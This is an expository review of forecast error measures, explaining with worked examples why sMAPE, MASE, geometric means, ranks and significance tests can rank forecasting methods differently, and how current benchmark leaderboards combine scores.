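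Davydenko and Fildes (2016) argue in *Forecast Error Measures* that leaving out the most extreme scores, an obvious remedy, biases MASE. Scaled errors can't fall below zero but can be arbitrarily large, so removing the same share of scores from each end lowers the average.

### Franses's defence

*A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* (Franses, 2015) supports MASE because it works with the Diebold-Mariano test, a standard check of whether the difference in accuracy between two forecasts could be due to chance. The test takes the difference between the two methods' losses at each time step, averages these differences and divides the average by its estimated standard deviation. If the methods are equally accurate, the result should follow a standard normal distribution, so a value far from zero is evidence of a real difference. The test requires losses with a finite mean and variance. Absolute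 scaled errors meet this condition whenever absolute errors do, because they are absolute errors divided by a constant, but errors divided by a quantity that can come arbitrarily close to zero may not meet it.

Franses checked the argument by simulation. The series was the sum of two equally important variables and noise, and each of two models used only one of the variables, so neither had an advantage. He estimated the models on 1,000 observations, made 1,000 one-step forecasts, calculated the test statistic and repeated the procedure 10,000 times. The statistics followed the normal distribution for squared, absolute and absolute scaled errors, but were far from it for percentage errors, symmetric percentage errors and errors relative to the naive forecast.

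The result for symmetric percentage errors depends on the formula. Franses used the 1993 version of sMAPE, which has no upper limit when the actual and forecast values have opposite signs, and his simulated series took both positive and negative values. The M4 version is bounded, so its mean and variance are finite, and Franses's objection doesn't apply.

His argument is also too narrow to recommend MASE in general. On a single series, dividing every loss by the same number leaves the Diebold-Mariano statistic unchanged, so testing with MASE gives the same result as testing with the plain absolute error. Davydenko and Fildes's criticism is about scales that differ between series, so a test on one series cannot address it.

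## Why sMAPE and MASE can prefer different forecasts

When two methods forecast the same set of series, one can have the lower average sMAPE and the other the lower average MASE. One reason is that sMAPE divides an error by the level of the series, while MASE divides it by the series' past variability, so the same errors carry different weights in the two averages. Another is that when a future value is uncertain, the forecast with the lowest expected sMAPE may not have the lowest expected MASE.

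### Different weights for the same errors

Suppose a benchmark has two series that both have a MASE scale of 5. The actual value is 10 on the low series and 1,000 on the high one. Method A forecasts 12 and 1,010, and method B forecasts 14 and 1,004.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error, low series | 2 | 4 |
| Absolute error, high series | 10 | 4 |
| sMAPE, low series | 18.2% | 33.3% |
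| sMAPE, high series | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Mean sMAPE | 9.6% | 16.9% |
| MASE, low series | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| MASE, high series | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Mean MASE | 1.2 | 0.8 |

A has the lower sMAPE, and B has the lower MASE. A is two units closer on the low series, which lowers its sMAPE there by 15 percentage points relative to B. B is six units closer on the high series, but this lowers its sMAPE there by only 0.6 points relative to A. Each unit of error adds 0.2 to MASE on either series, so B's six-unit advantage outweighs A's two-unit advantage.

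A's miss of 10 on the high series is only 1% of the actual value, but it is twice that series' usual movement.

The reversal depends on the two series having the same scale at very different levels. If the high series had a scale of 500, in proportion to its level, A would score better on both measures, with a mean MASE of 0.21 against 0.40. Such reversals are therefore more likely in a benchmark whose series differ widely in volatility relative to their level.

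The weights can also reverse a ranking within one series, because sMAPE's divisor changes from step to step. Suppose the ice-cream shop sells 110 units in July and 40 in December. Method X forecasts 102 and 36, and method Y forecasts 105 and 34. Y's errors total 11 units and X's total 12, so Y has the lower MASE whatever the scale. X has the lower sMAPE, 9.0% against 10.4%, because it is closer in December, when sales are low.

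### Different targets under uncertainty

A forecaster who is unsure about next month's sales can describe them with a probability distribution. sMAPE and MASE score only point forecasts, so the forecaster has to reduce the distribution to a single value, and the best value depends on the measure.

Suppose a forecaster knows that sales will be 1 unit with probability 0.45, 5 units with probability 0.10 and 10 units with probability 0.45. The table gives the expected score of four forecasts, including the mean, 5.45.

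| Forecast | Absolute error | sMAPE | MAPE | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.45 | 87.0% | 48.5% | 38.05 |
| 5 | 4.05 | 90.0% | 202.5% | 18.45 |
| 5.45 | 4.10 | 89.5% | 221.6% | 18.25 |
| 10 | 4.55 | 80.3% | 415.0% | 38.95 |

The forecaster has the same knowledge in every row, but expected sMAPE and expected MASE are lowest for different forecasts. The median, 5, has the lowest expected absolute error and also the lowest expected MASE, because MASE divides the absolute error by a constant. A forecast of 10 has the lowest expected sMAPE.

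sMAPE favours 10 because the score flattens out as it approaches 200%. If the outcome is 1, a forecast of 5 already scores 133%, and a forecast of 10 scores 164%, which is not much worse. In return, the forecast of 10 is exactly right 45% of the time. With absolute error, the extra five units would cost as much as any other five, so the compromise in the middle is better.

The survey *Forecasting* (2020) lists the best forecast for each common measure. For the absolute error and MASE, it is the median. For sMAPE, it is an unnamed value that usually has to be found numerically. For MAPE, it is the "(−1)-median", which is the median after dividing each outcome's probability by the outcome and rescaling. In the example, this gives the outcome 1 almost all of the weight, so the lowest forecast has by far the best MAPE.

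The gap between the targets of sMAPE and MASE is often much smaller than in this example. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) uses a gamma distribution with a mean of 2, which has a single peak and a long right tail, as sales often do. The best forecast is 2 for squared error, 1.678 (the median) for absolute error and 0.693 for MAPE. For sMAPE it works out at about 1.74, close to the median. The targets are identical for a lognormal distribution, in which the outcome is as likely to be above the median by a given factor as below it by that factor. The targets therefore differ clearly mainly when the distribution has an unusual shape, such as two separate likely values or a large probability of zero. For most other series, the weights are more likely to cause a reversal.

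### Gneiting's and Kolassa's arguments

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) sets out the general theory, in which a measure is consistent for a summary of the distribution, such as the mean or the median, if reporting that summary always gives the lowest expected score. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. If researchers ask for "a forecast" without naming the measure or the summary, a skilled forecaster may report a sensible number and still score worse than an unskilled one.

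Gneiting demonstrated this with 100,000 simulated daily values of a volatile asset and three forecasters. The statistician knows the process and forecasts the true mean for each day, while the optimist always forecasts 5 and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05. The statistician has the lowest mean squared error, at 5.07, compared with 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist has a slightly lower mean absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 compared with 0.97. The simulated values are strongly skewed, so the median is less than half the mean and the pessimist's forecast is often closer to the outcome.

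If the statistician reports the median instead, the absolute error falls to 0.86 and the pessimist loses. The earlier ranking arose because the forecasters were asked for one summary and scored with a measure suited to another. Gneiting recommends that researchers either announce the measure in advance or ask for a specific summary and score it with a measure consistent for that summary.

Practice was quite different from this when Gneiting wrote. He found 32 papers in the 2008 *International Journal of Forecasting* that scored forecasts by their average error. Of these, 21 used squared error, 10 absolute error, 8 percentage error and 4 other measures, so some must have used more than one.

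Kolassa made this argument about the M4 competition in an invited commentary, *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020). According to the survey *Operational Research* (2023), he showed that different forecasts minimize different measures and that scoring one point forecast on several of them makes little sense. A forecaster who does well on sMAPE and badly on MASE may have optimized for sMAPE. By contrast, the textbook chapter *Error measures* suggests looking at several measures, as long as readers remember that a different forecast minimizes each one.

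Kolassa's objection applies less to a combined score such as OWA. A fixed weighted average of sMAPE and MASE is a single measure with its own best forecast, so entrants can aim for that forecast if they know the exact formula beforehand. Castle and colleagues, for example, did not know it beforehand in M4.

The choice of target also matters when a business adds forecasts together, because only means are certain to add up correctly. Suppose sales in each of two shops follow the gamma distribution above and are independent. The medians, 1.678 each, add up to 3.356, but the median of total sales is 3.672. Adding the forecasts that minimize expected MASE for each shop therefore gives a forecast that is too low to minimize expected MASE for total sales.

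### The all-zero forecast

Intermittent series are the clearest practical case in which minimizing expected MASE leads to a forecast that few users would want. If a series is zero more than half the time and nothing helps to predict when sales will occur, its median is zero, so a forecast of zero has the lowest expected MASE. *Error measures* illustrates this with random sales averaging 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6 units per period, all with a median of zero.

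In 2026, Ebrahim and colleagues tested the effect on simulated sales. Each period had a 30% chance of a sale, and a sale averaged five units, so mean demand was 1.5 units and the median was zero. They generated 200 series at each of four lengths, from 24 to 200 observations, and forecast 12 steps ahead. The table gives the range of average scores over the four lengths. AutoARIMA automatically chooses the form of an ARIMA model, and Syntetos–Boylan is a classical method designed for intermittent series.

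| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|
| Zero at every step | 0.668–0.718 | 0.785–0.825 |
| TimesFM 3.0, median | 0.683–0.780 | 0.774–0.806 |
| TimesFM 3.0, approximate mean | 0.915–1.002 | 0.694–0.760 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.924–0.996 | 0.698–0.765 |
| Syntetos–Boylan | 0.921–1.025 | 0.694–0.763 |
| Average of past sales | 0.924–0.975 | 0.692–0.744 |

The all-zero forecast had the lowest MASE at every length. TimesFM 3.0 came close, as did the four other pretrained forecasters in the study, which scored between 0.678 and 0.786. All five scored much better than the classical methods. RMSSE uses squared errors and so favours the mean. On that metric, ARIMA, ETS, Theta and the Syntetos–Boylan method all beat TimesFM 3.0 at every length, and the average of past sales did at least as well as any of them.

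Pretrained forecasters get better MASE scores on intermittent demand because they forecast almost no demand, so the scores alone don't show that they are better at this task. Ebrahim and colleagues calculated that a business that ordered stock according to these forecasts would persistently run out.

The two rows for TimesFM 3.0 come from the same model. For each step, it produces nine values, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of its predicted distribution, and its standard point forecast is the median. When Ebrahim and colleagues instead averaged the nine values, which approximates the mean, its RMSSE fell and its MASE rose, both to the level of the classical methods. The predicted distribution did not change, so the reversal in this experiment comes from whether the forecast targets the median or the mean, and it is little evidence of which family of methods is more skilled.

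sMAPE gives a third order. The naive forecast has the lowest score of the study's six main methods, at 84% to 87%, and TimesFM 3.0 has the highest, at 192% to 199%. A forecast of exactly zero would score about 60%, since the 70% of periods without sales would cost nothing and the rest would cost 200% each. TimesFM 3.0's forecasts are mostly close to zero but rarely equal to it, so they score 200% whenever there are no sales. Two forecasts that are almost the same for any practical purpose, and have almost the same MASE, are therefore more than 130 percentage points apart on sMAPE. Ebrahim and colleagues dismiss sMAPE as uninformative on these series.

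### How often the measures disagree on ordinary series

Ebrahim and colleagues also scored forecasts for 1,000 monthly series from M4, which contains no intermittent series. AutoETS, the exponential smoothing counterpart of AutoARIMA, has a lower sMAPE than AutoARIMA (8.45% against 8.50%) but a higher MASE (0.966 against 0.939).

Different weights are the likelier explanation here, because both methods normally forecast the centre of a roughly symmetric distribution. They would explain the result if AutoARIMA did relatively well on series that change little relative to their level, where an error counts for more in MASE than in sMAPE. But AutoETS's lead on sMAPE is only 0.6% of the score, compared with AutoARIMA's 2.8% lead on MASE, so the sMAPE order could easily change in another sample of 1,000 series.

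The study reports both sMAPE and MASE for 26 methods and model settings, and the two measures order only 25 of the 325 pairs differently, or about 8%. In most of these 25 pairs, the two methods score close to each other on at least one measure. FFORMA, the M4 runner-up, ranks first on both measures.

*ModelRadar* (Cerqueira, 2025) similarly concludes from earlier research that most measures agree on the best model when the sample is large enough. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2021) tested this in a large empirical study and found only small discrepancies between measures, especially between measures of the same type. sMAPE is a percentage measure and MASE is a scaled one, so they should disagree somewhat more than measures of the same type. These findings don't contradict Gneiting, whose argument matters most when the distribution is strongly skewed. But they suggest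 that on data like M4's, a forecaster with a large lead on one measure will usually lead on the other too.

Some apparent reversals also have a simpler cause, which is that the two metrics were averaged over different series. Ebrahim and colleagues report that on one of their simulated seasonal processes, the seasonal naive forecast has the lowest MAPE while AutoARIMA has the lowest MASE at every length from 48 observations up. They attribute the difference to MAPE's asymmetry, but their MAPE figures also include series with only 24 observations, on which AutoARIMA did badly. Averaging their MASE results over all four lengths gives the same order as MAPE, with the seasonal naive forecast first at 1.03, followed by TimesFM 3.0 at 1.23 and AutoARIMA at 1.27.

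### Training on the scoring measure

If each measure has its own target, a method should score better when it is trained to minimise the measure used to score it. This matters when comparing neural and classical methods because software for ETS and ARIMA usually estimates parameters in a way that is close to minimising squared error, whereas researchers can train a neural network on almost any measure.

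A global model can benefit further, because the weight of each series in training affects the model's forecasts for all the others. Training on sMAPE gives more weight to series with low values, and training on MASE to series with small scales.

Hewamalage and colleagues criticise papers for unfairly comparing methods by mean absolute error after training only the proposed method on absolute error and all its rivals on squared error. A related concern applies to old competition results. *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models* (2023) argues that sMAPE, despite its known problems, may be the fairest measure for comparing a new method with the M3 entries, because the entrants would have optimised their methods for it. Rescoring the M3 forecasts with MASE doesn't solve this problem, because the entrants can no longer optimise their forecasts for MASE.

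Several researchers deliberately train on the scoring measure. *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation* (2022) fits a combination of methods using M4's measures, OWA, sMAPE and MASE. *A Trainable Reconciliation Method for Hierarchical Time-Series* uses MASE for both training and scoring and reports that matching the two was effective. The TimesFM 3.0 result indicates the possible size of the benefit. On the intermittent series, reporting the median instead of the approximate mean lowered its MASE by roughly a quarter without retraining.

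On other data the benefit may be negligible, because the mean and the median are nearly equal when the predicted distribution is symmetric. When Ebrahim and colleagues made the same switch on their eight other simulated processes, the average MASE changed by more than 0.01 on only one, a series with a sudden shift in level, where it was 0.835 with the median and 0.875 with the approximate mean.

*RNN(p) for Power Consumption Forecasting* (2022) also found that the training measure made no difference to a ranking. The study compares three versions of a neural network for hourly electricity demand, which differ in the past hours they use. After retraining with absolute instead of squared error, the versions finished in the same order, with MAPEs of 2.15%, 2.10% and 2.06%. This evidence is limited because all three versions switched to the new measure together, whereas the unfair comparisons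 that Hewamalage and colleagues describe involve methods trained on different measures.

Training on the scoring measure has drawbacks too. The nearly constant series that can distort MASE scores also make MASE unstable as a training measure. With sMAPE, training can settle on the wrong forecast. In the example with outcomes of 1, 5 and 10, the expected sMAPE is lowest at 10 but also has a local minimum at 1, where a small move in either direction makes the score worse. Neural networks learn through many small adjustments, so a network that starts with a low forecast could stop at 1.

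Percentage measures can also produce biased forecasts. *N-BEATS neural network for mid-term electricity load forecasting* (2020) trains on a modified MAPE with a parameter, τ, that sets how differently it penalises forecasts above and below the actual value. When τ is 0.5, the measure is ordinary MAPE. When τ is 0.45, it penalises a forecast that is too high 1.22 times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount. The researchers choose τ on validation data to offset any bias caused by training on MAPE, and conjecture that the same approach would work for sMAPE. But removing the bias may not improve the MAPE score, because the forecast with the lowest expected MAPE is usually below the mean.

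## Combining errors across series by mean, median, geometric mean and rank

Scoring the forecasts gives researchers one score for each method on each series, often thousands in all, which they must reduce to one number per method. How they do this matters because the scores are usually skewed to the right. MASE can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, so most scores lie fairly close together and a few lie far above the rest. A score can be this high because the series' level shifts just after the forecast origin, the method fails on the series, or the series' training scale is tiny. These extreme scores raise the mean but hardly affect the median.

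The table shows the MASE of two methods on five series.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Series 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Series 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Series 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Series 4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Series 5 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| Mean | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Median | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Geometric mean | 1.13 | 0.99 |
| Series won | 4 | 1 |
| Mean rank | 1.2 | 1.8 |

A has the better median and mean rank and wins four of the five series, while B has the better mean and geometric mean. The disagreement comes entirely from series 5. If A had scored below 2.0 there, it would have led on every summary. Between 2.0 and 3.2, it would have lost only on the mean, and above 3.2 it loses on the geometric mean too. Its median would be 0.8 at any score from 1 to 1,000 on that series.

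### Mean and median

The mean suits a user whose costs add up across series. If each unit of scaled error costs the same on every series, A's errors cost 9.0 units in total and B's cost 5.0. B is therefore the better choice for a firm that must use one method for all five products, even though A is more accurate on four of them. M4's official score, OWA, uses means.

The mean of skewed scores is imprecise because a few series determine much of its value. A second sample from the same source could reverse the ranking of the forecasters if it had one more or one fewer extreme series.

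The median describes the typical series and is much more stable than the mean, but it doesn't reflect failures that affect fewer than half of the series. A method can even have the better median while losing most of the comparisons. Suppose one method has errors of 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 on three series and another has errors of 0.9, 2.5 and 2.9. The second method wins on two series but has the worse median, 2.5 against 2.0.

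Mean and median errors can move in opposite directions on real data. In Davydenko and Fildes's study, expert adjustments to forecasts raised the mean absolute percentage error from 47.9% to 56.9% but lowered the median from 25.0% to 20.0%. When the most extreme 2% of errors were left out, the mean still rose, but by less, from 34.5% to 37.2%. Several earlier studies of such adjustments had found the same pattern.

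Davydenko and Fildes are cautious about concluding from these figures that experts usually help and occasionally do great damage, though a manager could reasonably read them that way. Many of the largest percentages came from months with low sales, when even a small miss produces a large percentage. They don't recommend the median either, because it ignores large errors even when these are a normal part of a method's performance, and it can mislead when two methods have differently shaped error distributions.

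### The geometric mean of relative errors

Davydenko and Fildes recommend an average that starts from relative errors. For each series i, they divide the method's mean absolute error on the test data by the reference method's, which gives a ratio rᵢ. They then compute

AvgRelMAE = exp[(Σ nᵢ ln rᵢ) / (Σ nᵢ)]

where nᵢ is the number of forecasts for the series. If every series has the same number, this is the geometric mean of the ratios, the nth root of the product of n ratios. A result of 0.90 means that the method's error is 10% lower than the reference method's on this average.

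Fleming and Wallace argued for the geometric mean in a 1986 paper on summarising benchmark results. Their argument was that when relative errors are averaged with the arithmetic mean, which method looks better can depend on which one is the reference. In the five-series example, A's errors relative to B's are 0.67, 0.78, 0.80, 0.90 and 5.00. Their arithmetic mean is 1.63, so A looks 63% worse than B. With A as the reference, B's relative errors are 1.50, 1.29, 1.25, 1.11 and 0.20. Their mean is 1.07, so B looks 7% worse than A.

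The geometric means are 1.13 and 0.88. They are reciprocals, so both comparisons favour B. The order of more than two methods also stays the same whichever one is the reference, but with an arithmetic mean of ratios, a researcher could change the ranking by choosing a different reference.

The geometric mean weighs changes in error by their ratio, so halving one error from 0.02 to 0.01 fully offsets doubling another from 3 to 6, although the second change is 300 times as large in absolute terms. A's failure on series 5 affects the geometric mean but not the median, and it affects the geometric mean much less than the mean.

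The geometric mean is also very sensitive to errors close to zero. If a spare part has no sales during the test period and a method correctly forecasts zero, its relative error on that series is zero. The product of all the ratios is then zero, so the method gets a perfect overall score however badly it forecasts the other series. If the reference method has no error, the ratio has no finite value.

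The problem is worse when researchers take a ratio for every forecast instead of every series, as an older measure called the geometric mean relative absolute error does. Davydenko and Fildes compare two methods whose errors have the same variance and expected squared error. One method's errors follow a normal distribution, while the other's follow a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, so they are usually smaller but occasionally very large. The geometric measure gives a ratio of 0.69, which makes the second method look 31% better. AvgRelMAE mostly avoids this by averaging the errors within each series first. According to Davydenko and Fildes, the remaining bias is usually negligible with more than five forecasts per series.

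Taking logarithms also makes it safer to leave out extreme scores. Leaving them out biases MASE, but the logarithms of relative errors are often roughly symmetric, so their average is biased less. When Davydenko and Fildes left out the top and bottom 5%, their estimate for the expert adjustments moved only from 0.90 to 0.89.

### Mean rank and win rate

Ranks discard the size of the errors altogether. To compute a mean rank, researchers order the methods on each series or task and average each method's places. For the win rate, they count the head-to-head comparisons that a method wins:

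win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / [R × (M − 1)]

Here R is the number of tasks and M is the number of methods. Shchur and colleagues show that mean rank and win rate always put the methods in the same order, because the win rate equals (M − mean rank) / (M − 1). In the five-series example, A's mean rank of 1.2 corresponds to a win rate of 80%. They also show that Bradley–Terry scores, which resemble chess Elo ratings, give the same order if every method is tested on every task.

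Counting a tie as half a win matters for intermittent series, where different methods often make identical forecasts. Suppose two methods both forecast zero for six of ten products, and the first wins on three of the rest and loses on one. Its win rate is 60% if ties count as half a win, but only 30% if they don't count, which makes it look like the worse method. Davydenko and Fildes raise this problem with "Percent Better", an older measure that counts only strict wins.

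A single disastrous series can't dominate a mean rank, since the worst a method can do is come last. But ranks also turn tiny differences into large ones. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo et al., 2024) compared models partly by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the error of a whole predicted distribution. On the benchmark's sales data, five neural models had CRPS values between 0.364 and 0.371 relative to the seasonal naive forecast, but their mean ranks ranged from 2.75 to 8.00. The model with the lowest CRPS had the worst mean rank of the five.

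A mean rank also depends on which other methods are compared. Suppose four poor methods join the five-series example, each scoring 1.5 on every series. They rank below both A and B on series 1 to 4, but on series 5 they rank below B and above A, which drops from second place to sixth. A's mean rank rises from 1.2 to 2.0 while B's stays at 1.8, so B now leads even though neither method's forecasts have changed. The mean, median and geometric mean of each method's errors stay the same.

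### How current leaderboards combine the scores

GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME (the benchmark from *It's TIME*) all take the arithmetic mean of MASE within each task, divide it by the seasonal naive forecast's score on that task, and combine the ratios across tasks with a geometric mean. GIFT-Eval and fev-bench also report a statistic based on ranks.

| Leaderboard | Tasks | Score across tasks | Statistic based on ranks |
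|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval | 97 | Geometric mean of relative MASE | Mean rank |
| fev-bench | 100 | Skill score | Win rate |
| TIME | 98 | Geometric mean of relative MASE | None in the main comparison |

GIFT-Eval's scoring rule has changed since its launch. In 2024, Aksu and colleagues scored point forecasts by MAPE and gave each model a mean rank based on CRPS, so that no single data set would skew the result. Salesforce, which runs the leaderboard, later switched the point forecasts to MASE and the averaging to a geometric mean, according to a note in the code of its *GIFT-Eval* page. Since August 2025, viewers have also been able to sort models by their mean rank on MASE, according to the update log of Salesforce's *GIFT-Eval Time Series Forecasting Leaderboard*. GIFT-Eval scores from 2024 are therefore not comparable with current ones. *t0* (2026), which introduces a pretrained forecaster,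 reports a current score of 0.6865 for the more accurate of its two versions, a MASE about 31% below the seasonal naive forecast's.

Mean ranks on GIFT-Eval go out of date as new entries are added, even when the rule stays the same. New entries can also change the order of the old ones, as the example with four poor methods shows. *TW3Cast* (2026), another GIFT-Eval entry, ranks itself against the 129 complete entries on the leaderboard as of 14 September 2026 and dates every position it reports.

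The skill score that fev-bench uses is one minus a geometric mean:

skill score = 1 − exp[(1 / R) × Σ ln cᵣ]

where cᵣ is the model's error on task r divided by the seasonal naive forecast's, with values below 0.01 raised to 0.01 and values above 100 lowered to 100. These limits deal with errors close to zero. A model that matches the seasonal naive forecast on 99 tasks and forecasts the hundredth perfectly gets a skill score of 4.5%. Without the lower limit it would get 100%. The cost is that an error 100 times the seasonal naive forecast's counts the same as one 10,000 times as large.

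A skill score also depends on how accurate the seasonal naive forecast is. Qiao and colleagues found that most pretrained forecasters beat it by a wider margin on non-stationary series, whose statistical properties change over time. They attribute this partly to the seasonal naive forecast's poor accuracy on such series. A skill score of 30% on one benchmark can therefore reflect less skill than 20% on another.

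Shchur and colleagues report both the skill score and the win rate because the skill score accounts for the size of the differences between models and doesn't change when models are added, while the win rate limits the influence of any one task. When the two measures rank a pair of models differently, as they do for fev-bench's classical combination and the Temporal Fusion Transformer, one model probably wins slightly more often while the other wins by more or loses by less.

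Neither statistic directly measures how badly a model can fail. In *Chronos-2*, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) add improvability, the average gap between a model and the best model on each task. Improvability by MASE on fev-bench is 4.5% for Chronos-2 and 10.5% for the next best model. Ebrahim and colleagues report the worst case. They divide each method's mean MASE by the best method's in the same simulated scenario, then take the largest ratio across scenarios. In the five-series example, the largest ratio is 5.0 for A and 1.5 for B. Like ranks, both measures depend on which other methods are compared.

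#### What counts as one task

All three leaderboards use an arithmetic mean within each task and the skill score or geometric mean across tasks, so the grouping of series into tasks can decide the winner. For example, if A had scored 3.0 instead of 6.0 on series 5, B would win with a mean of 1.0 against 1.2 when the five series form one task, but A would win with a geometric mean of 0.98 against 0.99 when each series is its own task. Dividing by the seasonal naive forecast's score wouldn't change either winner, because it scales A's and B's figures by the same factor.

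This may be one reason Qiao and colleagues obtained a different order when they treated individual series as the units. They chose the geometric mean partly because it is less sensitive to outliers than the arithmetic mean, but outliers within a task still affect that task's arithmetic mean.

Grouping also gives series very unequal weights. One GIFT-Eval task contains the 48,000 monthly series from M4, while some others contain 22 or fewer. Because every task counts equally, a series in one of these small tasks has more than 2,000 times the weight of an M4 monthly series. Some data sets also count several times, since GIFT-Eval often scores them at a short, a medium and a long horizon. Shchur and colleagues count 55 data sets behind its 97 tasks, compared with 96 behind the 100 tasks in fev-bench.

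Weighting tasks equally prevents M4 from determining the whole ranking. It is still a choice about which data matter, and a retailer with thousands of monthly series might reasonably choose other weights. The choice seems to matter little, at least in fev-bench, where the ranking hardly changed when Shchur and colleagues gave equal total weight first to every subject area and then to every data frequency.

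### One Danish series among 47

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, found the weakness of the mean by accident while comparing 13 forecasters on several groups of series, including 47 hourly series from the Danish electricity grid. One of the 47 recorded hydroelectric generation in an area with no hydroelectric plants, so it was almost constant and its MASE scale was close to zero.

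On this group, the study's two neural models that train on each data set had a mean MASE of around a million. The group has 47 series, so their MASE on the hydroelectric series alone must have been around 47 million. A method that repeats the last value makes almost no error on a constant series, but a neural network's forecasts are rarely exactly constant, and dividing even a tiny deviation by a scale close to zero gives a huge scaled error.

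The two models performed normally on the other series, and ranking the methods led to the same conclusion with or without the hydroelectric series. Moghadasi and Ghaderi then excluded any series with fewer than three distinct values in its input data, which removed only the hydroelectric one. After that, no method had a mean MASE above 1.45 on the group.

The case is a good reason to check means against ranks or medians, but it doesn't show that ranks are better in general. The failure was harmless because it affected forecasts for plants that don't exist, which nobody needs. If the two models had instead produced absurd forecasts of the grid's total demand, their mean ranks would have looked just as normal, while the mean error would have revealed the problem.

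The two-step rule of current leaderboards would have reduced the problem but not removed it. If a model's relative error were a million on one of GIFT-Eval's 97 tasks and unchanged on the others, its final score would rise by 15%, easily enough to drop a leading model several places. fev-bench caps relative error at 100, so the same failure on one of 100 tasks would raise the geometric mean by less than 5%.

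Mean errors and mean ranks can also order forecasters differently when none of the data is faulty. On 500 monthly series of Wikipedia page views in the same study, AutoETS has a slightly better mean rank than the seasonal naive forecast, 8.01 against 8.30, but its mean MASE is 14% higher, 0.941 against 0.822. This is most likely because AutoETS often does a little better and sometimes does much worse.

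### When two significance tests disagree

Testing whether a difference between two methods could be due to chance involves the same choice between summaries, because each test examines a particular one. Two common tests are the paired t-test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which both start from the difference between the two methods' scores on each series.

The paired t-test tests whether the mean difference is zero. It divides the mean difference by its standard error, so a few large differences can determine the sign of the result. In the five-series example, A's score minus B's is −0.3, −0.2, −0.2, −0.1 and 4.8. The mean is 0.8, which favours B.

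The signed-rank test ranks the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks of each method's wins. A's four wins have ranks 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 4, for a total of 10. B's single win has rank 5, and would have even if the difference had been 0.4 instead of 4.8. The test therefore leans towards A. Its null hypothesis is that the differences are balanced around zero. The matching estimate of the typical difference is −0.15, the median of the averages of all pairs of differences, including each difference paired with itself. The two tests lean towards different methods, but five series are too few for either to establish anything.

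The t-test and the signed-rank test disagreed when Ebrahim and colleagues compared the MASE of TimesFM 3.0 and the seasonal naive forecast on simulated intermittent series. The t-test showed TimesFM 3.0 to be better at each of the four series lengths, with p-values below 0.0001. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference.) The signed-rank test showed no significant difference at any length, with p-values from 0.11 to 0.92. TimesFM 3.0 was slightly less accurate on 64.5% to 72.0% of the series, but the seasonal naive forecast had very large errors on a minority of the series.

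The way the data were simulated probably explains these percentages. The sales have no seasonal pattern, so the study used a seasonal period of 1, which makes the seasonal naive forecast repeat the last value. About 70% of the series end in a month without sales. For these, the seasonal naive method forecasts zero for every month, which gives the lowest possible expected MASE and is slightly better than TimesFM 3.0's forecasts just above zero. The other 30% end in a month with sales, and the method predicts the same amount for every future month. If that amount is five units, the expected error is about 4.0 units per month, compared with 1.5 for a forecast of zero.

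This pattern also explains why the signed-rank test found nothing. Suppose TimesFM 3.0 loses narrowly on 140 of 200 series and wins by a wide margin on the other 60. Its losses take ranks 1 to 140, which add up to 9,870, and its wins take ranks 141 to 200, which add up to 10,230. These sums are nearly equal, so the test result is non-significant, but this doesn't show that the two methods forecast about equally well, because many small losses are balancing fewer large wins.

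A test that only counted wins would have given a third answer, favouring the seasonal naive forecast. TimesFM 3.0 lost on at least 129 of 200 series, far more than chance would explain if each method were equally likely to win. For a user whose costs are proportional to scaled error, the t-test is the right test and TimesFM 3.0 is the better choice of the two. The seasonal naive forecast is better for a user who cares only about which method is closer on most series.

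Moghadasi and Ghaderi used the signed-rank test because MASE is strongly skewed, which can make a t-test unreliable. That is a sound reason, especially with few series, but the signed-rank test also tests a different hypothesis from the t-test. Davydenko and Fildes apply the signed-rank test to the logarithms of relative errors, which tests for a typical percentage difference rather than a typical difference in scaled error. They recommend it only if the logarithms are roughly symmetric, and otherwise suggest a binomial test of the median.

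Such disagreements seem uncommon when the errors are less skewed. Across all of Ebrahim and colleagues' simulated processes, the t-test and the signed-rank test agreed in 163 of 180 comparisons between TimesFM 3.0 and a classical method or the seasonal naive forecast. The largest group among the 17 disagreements was the four comparisons with the seasonal naive forecast on intermittent series.

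## Early comparisons of neural and classical methods

Neural networks did poorly in the early forecasting contests. In the M3 competition of 2000, an automated neural network had a sMAPE of 14.1%, compared with 13.0% for Theta and 15.5% for Naive2. A later contest, NN3, used monthly series from M3 and drew 22 neural and similar methods, none of which beat Theta. The one with the best sMAPE ranked third among all entries on that measure but only eleventh on MASE.

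The larger studies that followed are also dated, since none of them includes a pretrained forecaster. But they show that neural methods could compete only after researchers stopped training each network on a single short series and began to combine many networks.

### Networks fitted to one series at a time

In *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) compared eight classical methods with ten machine-learning methods, including six kinds of neural network. They used 1,045 monthly series from M3, each with 81 to 126 observations, and a horizon of 18 months. Ahmed and colleagues had already tested eight of the ten machine-learning methods on these series in 2010, but only against one another.

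On forecasts one month ahead, every classical method except Naive2 had an sMAPE between 7.1% and 7.3%. The best neural network scored 8.2%, not much better than Naive2's 8.6%. The LSTM, a recurrent network designed to retain information over long sequences, came last at 11.7%.

Makridakis and colleagues then used the two best networks to forecast all 18 months. One was a multilayer perceptron, which passes its inputs forward through layers of simple units. The other was a Bayesian version of it, which adds prior assumptions when estimating the weights. The table compares them with five of the eight classical methods and gives computing time as a multiple of the naive forecast's.

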